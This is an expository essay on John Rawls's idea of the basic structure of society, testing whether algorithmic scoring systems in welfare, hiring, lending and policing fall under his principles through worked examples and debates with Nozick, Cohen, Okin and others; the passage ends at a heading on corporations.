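# Rawls's Basic Structure of Society and Algorithmic Systems

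## Rawls's theory of justice and the idea of a basic structure

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher, best known for his theory of justice as fairness. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asked which principles free and equal people would choose to govern their society, and argued for two. He meant them only for what he called the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions, taken together as one system that assigns rights and duties and divides the benefits of cooperation. Governments and companies now use software to score, rank and sort people when they hand out some of those benefits, and writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence have turned to Rawls for a standard by which to judge that software.

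In a hypothetical case, Ana loses her job at a warehouse. She claims housing benefit, but the agency's software marks her claim as likely fraud, and payment stops while an official checks it. She applies for another job, and the employer's software ranks her 212th of 900 applicants, but the recruiters read only the top 50. A bank refuses her a car loan because its software puts her chance of default at 14 percent. The police department's software lists her street for extra patrols, and officers stop and question her twice in a month.

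In Rawls's theory, whether each of these four decisions is a matter of social justice depends on how it relates to the institutions that set Ana's prospects in the first place. The fact that each decision can harm her does not immediately settle the question. Neither does the fact that the state decides the benefit claim and carries out the police stops, while a private bank and a private employer owe her neither a loan nor a job.

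### What the basic structure is

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls defined the basic structure as the way the major institutions distribute fundamental rights and duties and divide the benefits of social cooperation. His examples of these institutions were the legal protection of freedom of thought and conscience, competitive markets, private property in the means of production, and the monogamous family. *Justice as Fairness* (2001), a late restatement of the theory, gave much the same list: the constitution with an independent judiciary, the legally recognized forms of property, the structure of the economy, and the family in some form.

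These lists include markets and property law, but no particular bank or landlord. People are born into the institutions listed and live their whole lives within them. A child born to a warehouse cleaner and a child born to a surgeon face different prospects before either has done anything to deserve them, and the effects of the structure are, in Rawls's phrase, "so profound and present from the start". Rawls also focused on the structure because fair bargains can lead to unfairness over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that constitutional and legal rules therefore maintain fairness in the background, leaving individuals free to act as they like within those rules.

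Firms, churches, unions and universities operate inside the basic structure, and the principles of justice bind them only indirectly. A university may choose its own curriculum, but it may not discriminate in ways that would undermine equal opportunity. In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, Rawls (1978) says explicitly that he is not seeking principles that fit all subjects equally.

The limits of the basic structure are disputed, and Rawls did not settle them. In 1999 he admitted that the concept was "somewhat vague". By 2001 he was defending the vagueness, writing that a sharp definition would risk prejudging what future conditions might call for. Scoring software is one such condition, so his lists alone are not enough to determine whether it belongs to the basic structure.

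### The two principles and their order

In the wording of 2001, lightly paraphrased, the principles are these:

1. Everyone has the same claim to a fully adequate set of basic liberties, and it must be a set that all can hold at once.
2. Social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if (a) they go with positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach, and (b) they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

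The basic liberties are a specific list, not liberty in general. In an earlier version of his principle, Rawls promised the "most extensive" scheme of liberties, but he changed this after criticism from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The list includes freedom of thought and conscience, the vote, freedom of association, the physical and psychological integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest. It does not include unlimited freedom of contract, so a bank cannot claim that a rule about its lending violates a basic liberty just because the rule limits whom it may turn away.

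Condition (a), fair equality of opportunity, requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. This takes open competition for jobs, schools open to all, and limits on concentrated wealth, so the absence of a rule against hiring people like Ana is not enough.

Condition (b) is the difference principle. Suppose a society has two income groups of equal size and three possible economic arrangements. Under equal division, each group has 20. A second arrangement pays more for scarce skills, and this incentive raises output, giving the better-off group 60 and the other 30. A third gives them 90 and 25. Under the difference principle, the second arrangement is best because the bottom group has the most there. Someone who wanted the largest total would choose the third. Rawls objected to that choice because it uses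 a bigger gain for those who have more to justify a loss for those who have less.

Rawls put his principles in a strict order, which he called lexical because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only once the first letters match. The basic liberties come before fair equality of opportunity, which comes before the difference principle, and all of them come before efficiency. On Rawls's account, a government may not take the vote from a group on the grounds that the group blocks policies needed for growth. It also may not exempt students from conscription merely because this builds up skills efficiently.

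The same rule applies to the officers who stop Ana. Savings in the police budget could never justify arbitrary stops. Protecting people from assault might justify some limit on liberty, because assault violates a basic liberty and Rawls allowed limits on liberty for the sake of liberty. But if the limit restricts some people more than others, it must be acceptable to those left with less liberty.

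### The original position

Rawls argues for these principles with a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own class, talents, race, sex, religion or plan of life, or even whether they are cautious or inclined to gamble. They still know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies hold together. Each wants to do as well as possible, takes no interest in how the others fare, and feels no envy.

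The veil of ignorance removes everyone's bargaining power. A landlord who does not know he is a landlord cannot hold out for terms that favor landlords. Since all the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, Rawls could treat their choice as that of one person picked at random. He argued that this person would reject utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total satisfaction, because nobody has a reason to accept a lasting loss to themselves in order to increase the total.

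The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi thought the argument for the difference principle rested on an extreme dislike of risk. Rawls agreed that this would be a very weak argument and blamed his own exposition for the impression. In the restatement he relied instead on reciprocity, the idea that those who gain more should do so on terms that also benefit those who gain less, and on the need for principles that citizens can publicly affirm. He also expected more agreement on the liberties than on distribution. That seems right, so anyone who uses the difference principle to judge a benefits system or a lender starts from the more contestable part of the theory.

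A blunter objection is that nobody signed this agreement, and a hypothetical contract binds no one. Rawls (1985) replied in *Justice As Fairness* that the original position is only a "device of representation". It sets out conditions that people already regard as fair, such as that the rich should not get to write the rules because they are rich, and works out what follows. This is a good reply for readers who accept the conditions, but Rawls could hope to persuade someone who thinks that natural talent entitles people to better terms only by further argument.

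### Primary goods and the least advantaged

People behind the veil don't know what they want out of life, so they need some other way to compare their prospects. Rawls's solution was to compare their shares of primary goods, the things people need whatever their aims, which avoids having to measure happiness. He listed five kinds: basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect. In 1971 he described primary goods as what any rational person wants, but by 2001 he described them as what citizens need to take part in society as free and equal persons.

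All four of Ana's encounters affect something on the list. The police stops affect her liberties, the job her income and occupation, and the benefit and the loan her means. The fraud flag may also affect the bases of self-respect, by which Rawls meant features of institutions, such as public recognition that citizens have equal rights, and not a feeling. An agency that treats a claimant as a probable cheat before anyone has looked at her file arguably weakens that recognition.

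In the simplest version of the theory, the least advantaged are the income class with the lowest expectations over a complete life, once everyone's liberties and opportunities are secure. Rawls suggested defining them roughly as either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He admitted that any such line is somewhat arbitrary. He also assumed that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range, which leaves out many of the people who depend most on benefits.

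Under this definition, the group has no fixed membership, because the people at the bottom of one economic arrangement may not be the people at the bottom of another. Race and sex do not define it either, because Rawls was describing a just society, where he hoped neither would affect anyone's basic rights or opportunities. Where they do, he said, the disadvantaged race or sex becomes a standpoint from which to judge the structure. By contrast, *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, explains that work on fair software tends to pick out "sensitive attributes" such as gender and ethnicity and compare results across them. A system could pass every such comparison and still leave the poorest worse off than they need be.

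The theory is also hard to apply to Ana because, as Rawls wrote, neither principle covers the distribution of particular goods to people identified by name. He called that allocative justice, the division of a given stock among known individuals who did not cooperate to produce it, and he warned that intuitions about it may be a poor guide to designing a society. A benefits office with a budget and a list of claimants looks rather like an allocator in this sense, but whether it is one depends on how its decisions come about.

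### How an allocation algorithm works

The bank's software will serve as the example, though the employer's, the agency's and the police department's have the same four parts.

It starts with records of earlier borrowers' incomes, debts and payment histories, and of what became of each loan. The bank then chooses a target, the outcome that the software is to predict, such as "missed three payments within two years". A program searches the records for patterns that connect the borrowers' details with the target, and uses those patterns to score each new applicant. Ana's 14 percent means that, of past borrowers whose records resemble hers in the ways the program picked up, about 14 in 100 met the bank's definition of default. Finally, the bank uses a threshold to turn the score into a decision, refusing anyone above 10 percent. The employer instead ranks applicants and cuts the list after the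 50th name because its recruiters have time to read only 50 applications.

People choose the target that an algorithm predicts. An employer who wants "good employees" has to define that in terms of recordable data, and may pick length of stay, sales figures or a supervisor's ratings. Each would rank the 900 applicants differently. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young to argue that such definitions are never neutral, since they reflect the traits and behavior that the evaluator finds desirable. Past data may also fail to measure the target accurately. An agency that wants to predict fraud has records only of the fraud its staff found, which depends on whom they investigated.

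People also choose the threshold, and their choice affects who gets a loan. Suppose the bank earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $2,700 on a default. If the chance of default is *p*, lending breaks even when (1 − *p*) × 300 = *p* × 2,700, which gives the 10 percent threshold. This calculation leaves out what a refusal costs a person who would have repaid. If the bank or a regulator put that cost at $200, a repaid loan would count for $500, the threshold would rise to 500/3,200, or about 15.6 percent, and Ana would get her car without any change in her score.

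The agency's rule, not the fraud score, stopped her payments during the check. Under a different rule, the same score would have led to a phone call. The term "algorithmic system" here therefore covers the software together with the staff, rules and data around it.

This partly answers the worry about named individuals. Someone at the bank set a target and a threshold without deciding about Ana in particular. Because these determine the prospects of every applicant with a record like hers, they seem more like a public rule than an allocation to a known person. But being general isn't enough to make a rule part of the basic structure, since a tennis club's membership policy is also general and isn't part of it.

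### Three separate questions

Rawls's two principles of justice apply directly to the basic structure, so it matters whether algorithmic systems are part of it. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* describes AI applications as artifacts that "co-mediate" the basic structure, which could mean that they belong to it or that they only stand between it and the people who live under it. If a bank's lending system is part of the structure, the two principles apply to it directly. If it is the firm's internal business, the principles apply to it only through the laws that bind the firm.

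Whether anyone can design justice into such a system is a separate question. Rawls assesses justice by people's shares of primary goods over a complete life, in a society whose institutions all work together. The bank's software uses only a loan application and a credit history. An engineer can quickly change the threshold from 10 to 15.6 percent, but the effect on the prospects of the least advantaged also depends on wages, rents, the terms of the loan and what other lenders do.

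Rawls had separate principles for institutions and individuals. His principles for institutions do not determine what the data scientist who built the bank's model owes to Ana, or whether the data scientist has any duties beyond obeying the law and doing her job well.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Police software might clearly belong to the basic structure, but no redesign could make it just if the injustice lies in the laws the officers enforce. Even if the bank's system falls outside the structure, the person who set its threshold might still owe Ana an explanation.

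## Why Rawls judges institutions rather than single transactions

Someone judging the bank's refusal of Ana's car loan would normally ask whether the bank lied, broke the law or treated her differently from other applicants. Rawls thought that judgments of single transactions like this could not add up to a theory of social justice, because a society can go badly wrong through transactions that all pass these tests. He explained why in *The Basic Structure as Subject*, and conceded in a note that *A Theory of Justice* had not done so sufficiently. The essay began as a conference paper in 1977. He expanded it in 1978, and it became Lecture VII of *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls put institutions first because fair agreements can, over time, destroy the conditions that made them fair, and because institutions shape people's lives from birth.

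### How fair agreements can undo themselves

Rawls developed the argument about agreements as a criticism of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. As Rawls read him, Locke held that if everyone's holdings start out just and everyone follows the rules for acquiring and transferring property, every later distribution is also just. Rawls found this view attractive but incomplete. He argued that it needs an account of the conditions that make an agreement fair, and that those conditions can erode even when no one breaks a rule.

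Suppose a large number of people willingly play a betting game in which nobody cheats. Each starts with 100 and, in every round, bets a fifth of what they hold on the toss of a fair coin, at even odds. After the first round, each person is equally likely to have 120 or 80, so the expected holding is still 100, and it stays at 100 however long the game goes on.

But a player who wins one round and loses the next ends up with less than 100. The win raises 100 to 120, and the loss then removes a fifth of that, leaving 96. A loss followed by a win also leaves 96. Each such pair multiplies the holding by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so a player with 25 wins and 25 losses ends with 100 × 0.96²⁵, or about 36. Since the average is still 100, other players must have the difference. After 50 rounds, about three-quarters of the players hold less than they started with, while the luckiest tenth hold about 56 percent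 of all the money.

Now suppose 50 rounds make up a lifetime, everyone has one child, and the children play the same game. If each child inherits the whole estate, the children start with what their parents had at the end. If the state instead takes half of every estate and divides the proceeds equally among the children, each child starts with 50 plus half of what their parent had.

| Parent's wins out of 50 | Parent's final holding | Child's start under the inheritance rule |
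|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.7 | 52 |
| 25 | 36 | 68 |
| 28 | 122 | 111 |
| 30 | 274 | 187 |

Without the rule, the child of the parent with 30 wins starts with 58 times as much as the child of the parent with 20. The rule reduces that ratio to about 3.6 without the state interfering in any of the bets.

A tax during people's lives counters the drift sooner. If the state takes 10 percent of every holding after each round and shares it out equally, someone who alternates wins and losses, starting with a win, ends with about 77 instead of 36. Even someone who lost all 50 bets would have about 36.

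The game makes the tax look better than it might be in practice, because the players keep betting however much the state takes, while real people might work or save less. Desmarais-Tremblay (2026), in *Incentives and taxation in Rawls’s institutional theory of justice*, finds that Rawls worried about this all his life. In 1967 Rawls proposed taxing inheritances and gifts to stop wealth from concentrating, and paying for public goods with a proportional tax on what people spend. He reasoned that if inheritance taxes did most to reduce inequality, there would be less need for progressive taxes on income. He never worked out a complete tax system, though, and treated the choice between progressive and proportional taxes as a matter of political judgment.

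Rawls objected to the effects of unequal holdings, not to inequality as such. In the next round of bargaining, a person with 4.7 has to take whatever wage or rent a person with 274 offers. Rawls argued that large concentrations of wealth undermine fair equality of opportunity. They also undermine what he called the fair value of the political liberties, which means that equally gifted and motivated citizens have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and reaching office, whatever their class. He used the term "background justice" for the conditions that must hold for people's agreements to remain fair.

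Rawls compared the rules that preserve background justice to the draft in professional basketball, where last season's champions choose last among the new players. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched enough to make the next season worth playing, and does not punish the champions, who did nothing wrong by winning.

### Fair procedures and the division of labor

A gambling example in *A Theory of Justice* seems to count against this focus on institutions. Rawls wrote that after a series of fair bets, the distribution of cash is fair whatever it turns out to be. He called this pure procedural justice, in which there is no independent standard for the right outcome, only a fair procedure that people have actually followed. Cutting a cake is different because equal slices are the right result, and having the cutter take the last slice reliably produces them. A criminal trial also has an independent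 standard, that all the guilty and nobody else should be convicted, but no procedure guarantees that result.

The person with 4.7 isn't simply unlucky in the way a losing gambler is. A gambler goes home to a life the game did not set up, but members of a society can't leave, and the results of one round set the terms of the next. Rawls therefore counted the rules that preserve fair conditions as part of the procedure. If the whole procedure is just, including inheritance law, and people follow it, he was willing to accept the resulting distribution without any official having to track who is ahead of whom.

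Rawls proposes a division of labor between two kinds of rules. Contract law and similar rules govern separate dealings between people, for instance by forbidding fraud. Taxation, inheritance law and public education keep the background conditions fair. Rawls did not think contract law could keep them fair on its own, however strict it was. A shopkeeper cannot know how one sale, together with millions of others, will affect the distribution of wealth in thirty years, so she could not obey a rule requiring her to find out. If other institutions look after the distribution, she can set her prices and choose her career as she likes, knowing that "elsewhere in the social system the necessary corrections" are under way.

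On this view, Hodgson (2012) explains in *Why the Basic Structure?*, individuals meet the demands of justice by obeying the rules of the basic structure and doing what is necessary to sustain it. They need not try to benefit the worst off through their personal choices. Rawls used the same restriction to answer Harsanyi, who had argued that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person does best, could not serve as a basis for morality. Rawls replied that he had never proposed it as one. In the form of the difference principle, maximin applies to background institutions, where other principles constrain it, and not to individual decisions such as which of two patients a doctor should treat.

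The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to Rawls's restriction to institutions, arguing that people's choices within the rules also affect who gets what. Porter (2009), in *The division of moral labour and the basic structure restriction*, considered five ways of defending Rawls by assigning some values to institutions and others to individuals, and rejected all five. Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, denied that Rawls's focus on institutions leads to meager redistribution or allows unchecked selfishness. Whoever is right, Rawls's view lets individuals such as the shopkeeper leave distribution to institutions such as the tax system only if those institutions are in fact dealing with it.

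### Institutions and the people who grow up in them

Rawls's other reason for starting with institutions applies from birth, whereas the drift in the betting game takes many rounds to do damage. He listed three kinds of accident that affect people's lifetime prospects: the class they are born into, their native talents and their chances to develop them, and their luck during life, such as illness or the decline of a region's industry. Institutions do much to determine the consequences of these accidents, though they cannot abolish them. When Ana's warehouse lets her go, what happens to her next depends on what unemployment insurance pays and whether she can afford to retrain.

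Institutions also affect what people want. A girl who has never met anyone from her street who went to university may not aspire to go, and may later say sincerely that she never lacked an opportunity she cared about. Rawls thought institutions shape talent in much the same way. An ability can develop in many directions, and schooling, encouragement and social position determine which few it takes. If we treat wants and abilities as fixed and then ask which institutions suit them best, we ignore that institutions helped to produce them.

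Hodgson compares being born into a basic structure to joining a game already under way, with no option to refuse and with rules that cover much of life. For him, control over how people can form and pursue a plan of life at all matters more than the size of an effect. A stock-market crash may halve someone's savings, but laws about who can own property or enter a profession exercise this kind of control.

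Rawls wrote that he had no decisive argument for starting with the basic structure, and that the choice depended on how well the whole theory fit together. He was right to be cautious, because a person's native language and her parents' temperament also affect her deeply from birth, and few people would want principles of justice to regulate them. Martin (2016), in *A non-ideal global basic structure*, argues that Rawls's two reasons work only as a pair. She links the division of labor with his first principle, which protects liberty, and the deep effects of institutions with his second, which governs distribution. The pairing seems sensible but inexact, since the inheritance taxes that keep agreements fair also protect equality of opportunity, which belongs to the second principle.

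### Nozick's objection

Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, defended a view much like the one Rawls criticized in Locke. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick held that people are entitled to what they own if they justly acquired it when it was unowned, justly received it from someone entitled to it, or received it as redress for an earlier wrong. He concluded that a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold, whatever its overall pattern.

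Nozick asks his readers to imagine the distribution of wealth they think fairest. A million basketball fans then pay 25 cents each to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds two challenges in the story. First, if the original distribution was just and every payment was innocent, it is hard to see how the new distribution could be unjust. Second, if the fans were entitled to their quarters, they were surely entitled to give them to Chamberlain. People who stayed at home still have what they had before, so Nozick asks how they could have acquired a claim on his earnings.

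Rawls replied that the difference principle applies to public rules, which people know in advance, and not to individual transactions. Suppose the tax on Chamberlain's $250,000 is 70 percent. He signs his contract knowing that he will keep $75,000, and the fans buy their tickets under the same rules, so the state upsets nobody's legitimate expectations when it collects the rest.

This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls's principles require constant interference in people's lives, but it doesn't settle who owns the money, because taking someone's property can be foreseeable and still wrong. Rawls also needs to claim that people's entitlements come from the rules of a just basic structure, so that Chamberlain never had a full title to the $250,000 that a tax could infringe. Nozick rejected this because he thought people had rights before there were any political institutions. However,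 he called the principles of acquisition and transfer complicated truths and did not formulate them, so it is unclear how strong a title he could claim for Chamberlain.

The betting game suggests more directly that injustice comes from the lack of any rule to stop the accumulated results of bets or ticket sales from making people's later dealings unfair, rather than from any particular bet or sale. A woman who stayed at home has no claim on Chamberlain's quarters in particular, but she has an interest in the conditions under which her children will look for work and rent a home. Nozick would not have accepted this either. He argued that a worker with only one bad offer still accepts it voluntarily, provided that the people who narrowed her options acted within their rights. Rawls's view seems closer to ordinary judgment, since few people would call a starving man's contract fair merely because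 nobody had caused the famine.

Nozick also argued that a table of incomes can't show which distribution is just. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three possible distributions give A, B and C incomes of 12, 10 and 9, or 4, 22 and 13, or 20, 8 and 8. The difference principle favors the first, which has the highest minimum. But A is B's slave under the second distribution, suffers slavery-like exploitation for one week a month under the first, and is free only under the third. The argument succeeds against anyone who applies the difference principle on its own, but Rawls gave priority to the basic liberties, which would exclude both kinds of servitude before anyone compared incomes.

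### When a practice needs correcting

Rawls offered an ideal form of the basic structure as the guide for limiting and adjusting the results of social processes, but that ideal does not specify when the drift has gone far enough to call for a new rule. Ronzoni (2009), in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, comes closer to a test. On her account, justice may require new institutions when people or states deal with one another against unjustifiable background conditions, such as unbalanced bargaining positions, whether or not an institution responsible for those conditions exists yet.

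One of Ronzoni's examples is tax competition between states. A government cuts its company tax to attract a firm, and its neighbor responds by cutting its own. Each acts within its rights, but after enough rounds both may struggle to pay for schools, and neither can safely stop alone. Rawls set such cases aside by treating a society as a closed system. Ronzoni applies his reasoning to them and recommends new institutions where these are "the only way of preserving the justice of other, already existing ones", a passage Martin quotes.

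Unequal results alone do not meet this test. If the players in the betting game had staked matchsticks, the outcome would be just as unequal, but nobody would need to correct it, because matchsticks don't affect anyone's ability to turn down a bad job.

Martin objects that Ronzoni treats injustice as if it were always the erosion of something fair. A country that has barred women from owning property since its founding is plainly unjust, even though it never had a fair background to erode. Martin would require a new structure when existing institutions affect people's freedom to deal with one another on fair terms and have a pervasive effect on their life chances. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to find an earlier, fairer time for comparison. Ronzoni's phrase about unjustifiable background conditions arguably covers the property case already, so their views may be closer than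 Martin suggests.

A correction also has to address the actual obstacle. In *Two Concepts Of The Basic Structure, And Their Relevance To Global Justice*, Ronzoni describes an imaginary society whose constitution protects equal opportunity and whose schools give women privileged access to training for public life. The women were already well educated, because people expect a good wife to be a brilliant host and to teach her children. They stay out of public life because others disapprove of women who enter it. More schooling does not remove that disapproval. Ronzoni concludes that the society's institutions are not yet just, because institutions are just only if they realize the principles of justice in the circumstances they face.

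Ana's bank would lose money on average by lending to her, so its refusal may be defensible on its own. On Ronzoni's account, we should judge thousands of such refusals by their combined effect. If the people refused can borrow elsewhere on reasonable terms, or save up and apply again, the practice may need no correction. But if each refusal makes the next more likely, as feedback in credit scoring can, the same people may end up too short of money to turn down bad terms from employers and landlords. The practice would then need correcting, although the best remedy might be a public lender or a higher unemployment benefit rather than a change to the bank's software.

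## Which institutions belong to the basic structure

A public lender or a higher unemployment benefit would clearly belong to the basic structure. The warehouse that let Ana go is a harder case. Suppose it provides 9,000 of the 30,000 jobs in her town. Its pay scales and dismissal rules would then affect local people more than many laws do, but Rawls classed firms, like churches and universities, as associations within the basic structure rather than part of it. Ana's parents probably affected her prospects more than any employer did, and Rawls was inconsistent about whether the family belongs to it.

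It is hard to say which institutions belong to the basic structure partly because Rawls described it in several ways. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, distinguishes three: the institutions that set the terms of social cooperation, those that have a pervasive impact on people's lives, and those that coerce. An institution can fit one description without fitting another. For example, a border guard coerces foreigners who take no part in the economy or politics of the country that employs him.

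The table applies four tests of membership to the tax system, the family and a large employer such as the warehouse.

| Test | Tax system | Family | Large employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal coercion | In | Only family law is in | Out, but labor law is in |
| Profound effect on life prospects | In | In | In, if other jobs are scarce |
| Necessity for background justice | In | In, because it raises future citizens | Usually out |
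| Controlling influence over people's aims | In, as part of the legal system | In, because of its hold over children | Usually out, but in where people depend on it heavily |

### The four tests

Under the coercion test, an institution belongs to the basic structure if the state enforces its rules. A tax authority passes because it can seize the wages of someone who refuses to pay. Marriage, custody and inheritance law also pass, but the custom that a mother leaves work when a child falls ill does not. The warehouse fails too, because it can dismiss Ana but cannot fine or jail her.

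The philosopher Michael Blake singled out coercion because it restricts people's autonomy, their ability to form and pursue their own plans, and so needs a special justification. Hodgson points out that Rawls never explicitly gives coercion as his reason for starting with the basic structure. Contract law also fits the coercion test awkwardly because, as H. L. A. Hart observed, it gives people a power to make binding arrangements if they wish, whereas criminal law imposes duties on them whether they like it or not.

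Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's collected papers, instead emphasizes that basic institutions are unavoidable. According to Crooked Timber's *Freeman replies* (2008), he holds that people mostly follow the rules of these institutions voluntarily, but that no member of a society can avoid following them. *Freeman replies* objects that this blurs the line between a society's basic structure and its ethos, or shared attitudes. The objection is correct, since a woman in a society that disapproves of working mothers can't easily avoid the disapproval either.

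Rawls's remark about profound effects suggests that an institution belongs to the basic structure if it profoundly affects people's lives, regardless of enforcement. If parents regularly pay for their sons to go to university but not their daughters, this affects the daughters for life, although no law requires it. The warehouse also meets this test if the town has few other jobs. But the test excludes very little. An inspiring teacher can change the prospects of thirty children, but few people would call her part of the basic structure.

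Another possible test counts an institution as part of the basic structure if people's agreements could not stay fair over time without it. Taxes that limit the concentration of wealth pass this test, but the warehouse fails it as long as other employers offer decent terms. The family passes because someone has to raise children who will support fair institutions, although families also hand down the advantages that inheritance taxes are meant to limit.

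Freeman has a related criterion, based on what social cooperation requires. He argues that even a world without poverty would need principles for designing cooperative institutions and dividing their benefits and burdens. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013), in *Corporate institutions in a weakened welfare state*, report that his criterion leaves out universities and the mass media. They reply that firms depend on universities for educated staff, and that the criterion misses new practices that affect everyone's share of primary goods without being essential to cooperation.

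A worse defect of necessity tests is that they pick out only the institutions a just society would need. Slavery was not necessary for fair agreements, but it was as much a part of the basic structure of the United States in 1850 as the Constitution was.

Hodgson counts an institution as part of the basic structure if it has controlling influence, meaning that people have no reasonable choice but to work through it when they form and pursue their aims. He builds on Rawls's view that society is responsible for providing liberties, opportunities and a fair share of other primary goods, while individuals are responsible for adjusting their aims to what they can expect. Someone who earns little because she chose to write poetry therefore has no complaint of injustice if she had adequate options, but she does if unfair rules governed which aims she could adopt.

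The family passes this test because a small child cannot choose another household. Even a demanding religion usually fails it, because Rawls treats religions as associations that adults can leave. Hodgson thinks large corporations often influence people without controlling them. He allows that vulnerability matters, so a multinational's effect on the world's poorest people may be a primary concern of justice even when its effect on French citizens is not. By the same reasoning, the warehouse might have controlling influence over the town's unskilled workers but not over its accountants.

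### Parts of an integrated system

Hardly any law has controlling influence on its own. A 7 percent sales tax doesn't, and neither does a rule giving tenants two months' notice. If each law had to meet that standard individually, the basic structure would be nearly empty.

Hodgson avoids this result by relying on Rawls's definition of the basic structure as institutions that fit together into one system. Institutions that work together need to have controlling influence only as a group. For example, whether a tenant can move to another city for a better job depends on her lease, her notice period at work, the benefits she can claim between jobs and the taxes that pay for them. Together these may control her plans even though none of them does so alone.

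Structures outside this system can still qualify if they control people's lives on their own, as Hodgson thinks the family does, or if they affect how the system works at a deep enough level. He thinks a sexist ethos can do the latter. For instance, if employers, judges and voters all expect women to stay at home, a gender-neutral employment law will not give women the same options as men. He also mentions the conditions the International Monetary Fund attaches to its loans, because they shape the borrowing country's social and economic policy.

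The difference principle also applies to the system as a whole. Suppose a sales tax costs a poor household $400 a year, and the revenue pays for a benefit worth $900 to the same household. The tax alone makes the household poorer, but abolishing both would leave it $500 worse off. A part of the structure is therefore not objectionable merely because it fails, taken alone, to help the least advantaged.

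Hodgson's answer seems right for laws, which legislatures and courts deliberately fit together. It is less clear how closely a private body must be tied to the legal system to count as part of it, and the same question arises for privately owned scoring software.

### Cohen's dilemma

G. A. Cohen thought that no boundary could do what Rawls needed. He argued for this in *Where the Action Is*, an article from 1997 that he later revised. The argument runs as follows:

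1. Rawls applies his principles only to the basic structure, so they do not judge the choices that people make within just rules.
2. The basic structure consists either of legally coercive institutions alone, or of major institutions generally, including some that rest on custom and expectation.
3. Suppose only coercive institutions count. Rawls put the structure first because its effects are profound, but the family and other informal institutions affect people just as deeply. The boundary is then arbitrary by his own standard.
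4. Suppose informal institutions count as well. They exist only because people keep behaving in the expected ways, so it makes no sense to judge the institution and exempt the behavior.
5. Even if the behavior were not part of any institution, its effects would be reason enough to judge it.
6. Rawls must therefore accept an arbitrary boundary or apply his principles to personal choices, which means giving up the restriction.

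The fourth step is the least obvious. On a street where all the husbands and wives work full time, the wives might do 20 hours of housework a week and the husbands 6. Each couple that lives this way adds to the pressure on the others to do the same. If every couple stopped, there would be no unjust institution left to reform. A tax law seems different, because it stays in force between the votes that create or repeal it. Cohen later decided that he had overstated this contrast, since a law also needs broad compliance to structure anything. He thought this, if anything, strengthened his case.

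Cohen limits what he claims for the dilemma. In the revised version, behavior "at least partly" constitutes informal structure, and he accepts that structure and choice can be told apart in the economy. The dilemma therefore does not show that a surgeon who holds out for higher pay acts unjustly. Cohen supports that claim with a separate argument about the ethos of a just society. He also distinguishes the injustice of a pattern of choices from the blame that individuals deserve.

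His argument relies mainly on the family, which the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin had already examined in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Okin described a cycle in which girls who expect to be the main carers choose work that fits around children and pays less. When a couple has a baby, protecting the husband's career then makes financial sense. The wife's earning power falls further, which gives her less say at home and leaves her much poorer if they divorce. Okin also thought that children need a just family to develop a sense of justice.

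Many of Okin's remedies were legal. Employers would split a worker's wages between the worker and a partner who did most of the unpaid work at home, and after a divorce both households would have the same standard of living. Hodgson says that Okin largely convinced Rawls, who came to hold that principles of justice constrain family life from outside, for example by protecting the equal rights of wives. Beyond those constraints, Rawls wrote, society must rely on the "natural affection and goodwill" of the adults. Such legal measures would help many women, but they do not answer Cohen, because a couple could share every paycheck equally and still split the housework 20 hours to 6.

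### How far the replies succeed

Scheffler can be read as denying that a boundary at coercion would be arbitrary. In a passage Hodgson quotes, he says that because individuals are free and equal, setting up coercive institutions "poses a special justificatory problem". A government that takes a third of a woman's wages under threat of prison owes her a kind of explanation that a lazy husband does not. This is a reason to single out coercion regardless of the size of its effects. But Rawls appealed to profound effects instead, and a boundary at coercion would leave out most of what happens inside families.

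An essay in New Left Review instead argues that nobody can escape society's basic political and economic arrangements, whereas Cohen himself admits that people can act against the morality they were taught. Cohen does say that some husbands changed their behavior in response to feminist criticism. The reply works fairly well for those husbands, but young children can't escape their families any more than they can escape the tax system.

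Thomas Pogge replied in 2000 to Cohen and to Liam Murphy, who had argued that the same fundamental principles should govern institutions and personal conduct. Pogge defended separate principles, arguing that people who disagree about religion and personal morality need a common standard for the rules they impose on one another, but not for how each of them spends a salary. This is a good reason to have two sets of principles, but it doesn't determine which set covers the division of housework, so it leaves Cohen's question about the boundary open.

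Hodgson's reply goes furthest because it rejects the assumption that effects must count by their size. If the test is controlling influence, the basic structure includes the family without including every consequential choice. Hodgson applies this test to Cohen's example of an ethos that lets talented people demand high pay. In a society that already satisfies the difference principle, the worst off have secure rights and decent options. The ethos may leave them with less money than they could have had, but it does not control what they can do with their lives. Hodgson adds that the same ethos is more likely to control people in a very unjust society, where those at the bottom are more vulnerable.

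Cohen would presumably answer that the lost money matters too, and Rawls does count income as a primary good. Hodgson's reply is also weaker for the family. Hodgson suspects that something like fair equality of opportunity should apply inside it, and if so, parents who pay only for their sons' education are violating a principle of justice through a personal choice. Hodgson has shown that the restriction to the basic structure need not fail everywhere, but Cohen seems to be right about the family.

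### The dispute over corporations

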